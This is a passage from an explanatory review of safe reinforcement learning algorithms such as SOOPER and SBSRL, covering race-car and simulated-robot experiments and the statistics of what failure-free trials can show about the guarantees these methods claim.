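SOOPER's theorem also prescribes the size of the uncertainty penalty, which in the earlier example was large enough to hand control to the conservative policy immediately. In the experiments, SOOPER relied on the conservative policy less and less as it learned, so the penalty was presumably much smaller than the theorem prescribes. On the cart task, SOOPER satisfied the constraint more consistently with larger penalties and lost little reward.

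The neural version of SBSRL requires a policy to keep within budget on each of five networks. Vignola and colleagues call this version a heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems". They trained five starting models on the same recorded data and did five learning runs from each, for 25 runs per task. SBSRL stayed within budget in every episode on all five tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot. A similar learner without the safety constraints exceeded the budget on some tasks. On the cart task, using more than five networks gave a wider safety margin and slightly less reward.

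### A race car at 60 Hz

Both groups also trained a small remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind obstacles made of tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second, and the motors and the motion-capture system that tracked the car both had delays. Wendl and colleagues gave SOOPER a conservative policy from a physics simulator and ran the whole learning process five times. By the end, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of the conservative policy, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout. It also improved safely in a second set of five runs, where the conservative policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

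Vignola and colleagues used the same set-up to test SBSRL. To compensate for the delays, the model received the last five measurements and actions. This gave it 45 inputs, too many for a GP to be practical. They first trained on 25,000 recorded transitions and then ran 75 episodes with each of three seeds. SBSRL improved on the starting policy and stayed within its budget, while a version that used the average of the five cost predictions had higher costs.

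The cost in both experiments was mainly the energy of collisions with the tyres. Vignola and colleagues set their budget to allow light contact, so a car that stayed within it may still have hit something. Both papers report the average over seeds, so a single run could have exceeded the budget even if the average did not.

*SEVI* (2026) differs even more from the algorithms that have proofs. It uses evidential uncertainty, which has no error bound, to help decide when a recovery policy should take control of a robot that is learning to pull a block out of a stack.

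### What a clean record can show

If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn). This drops below 5% once pn exceeds 3, so after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% takes 300 such trials, and showing a rate below one in a million takes three million, which at ten seconds each is nearly a year of continuous driving.

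The episodes of one learning run are not independent, because they share a starting policy, a data set and a model. If they were, SBSRL's 225 episodes on the race car would put the failure rate below 1.3%. But the theorems' failure probability δ applies to a whole learning run, and there were only three runs. For so few runs, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate per run is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 63% for n = 3.

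The table applies this formula to each trial, assuming that every run stayed within its limit.

| Trial | Uncertainty estimate that ran | Why the proof does not apply | Learning runs | Upper limit on failure rate per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, quadrotor | GP with β = 2 | β had no proof behind it | 1 | 95% |
| ActSafe, pendulum and cart | GP, highest cost among sampled copies | sampling replaced the worst case | 5 per task | 45% |
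| SBSRL, pendulum and cart | GP, 30 samples | too few samples, drawn step by step | 5 per task | 45% |
| SBSRL, simulated robots | 5 neural networks | neural version | 25 per task | 11% |
| SOOPER, race car | neural ensemble | neural version | 5 per set-up | 45% |
| SBSRL, race car | 5 neural networks | neural version | 3 | 63% |

The 11% is optimistic, because the 25 runs on each task came from only five starting models, all trained on the same data.

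These limits also hold only for the conditions of the trial. The quadrotor that met an unexpected disturbance could have flown any number of times without that disturbance, and the problem would not have appeared. Simulators make it practical to run many trials, and *Controlled Invariant Sets for Gaussian Process State Space Models* (2024) checks a probabilistic guarantee on many random simulated runs before flying a real quadrotor. But a simulated run cannot reveal an effect that the simulator leaves out.

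### Is practical success evidence for the heuristics?

Vignola and colleagues defend the small number of samples by pointing out that their theorem covers the worst case over a very general class of systems, and that far fewer samples were enough in practice. The comparisons with mean-only planning support them. Versions that ignored uncertainty had higher costs under the same conditions on the pendulum, the cart and the race car, so the tasks were hard enough that not every controller would have been safe. SOOPER also stayed within budget on all its transfer tasks when random noise of up to 0.25 disturbed actions that range from −1 to 1. This noise breaks the theorem's assumptions, and the conservative policy had trained without it.

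Trials sample the benign part of the state space, because a cautious learner visits the states where its model is good and its conservative policy works. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about the states it avoided. A persistent change that is missing from the training data is a harder test than random noise, which appears in the data and tends to cancel out over time. In one such test, As and colleagues altered the motor gears and floor damping after training. ActSafe stayed safe consistently only when it used both the uncertainty penalty and the better optimiser.

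Repeated trials on one machine also cannot show how a method would do on others. In the SafeOpt simulations, β = 2 failed far more often on the worst function than on average. If a heuristic fails often on one machine in ten and never on the rest, a researcher with one machine has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, however many trials they run. If a researcher adjusts the uncertainty penalty until the runs on a task are safe, later runs on that task are also a weak test of the setting.

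The objection seems stronger where a failure would do great harm, but the defence is good enough otherwise. The trials are good evidence that uncertainty estimates reduce accidents on tasks like those tested, which may be enough for a toy car. They are not evidence for the theorems, because the tested algorithms did not meet the theorems' conditions, and their success could just as well come from a good starting policy, a generous budget or a sensible penalty. But Wendl and colleagues describe their hardware results as showing that the theory carries over to the real world.

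A stronger test is feasible for a machine this cheap. With all settings fixed in advance, 59 learning runs without a failure, or 4,425 episodes at 75 per run, would put the failure rate per run below 5% at 95% confidence. If the researchers also chose the car, the floor and the positions of the tyres at random for each run, the 5% bound would apply to that whole range of conditions.
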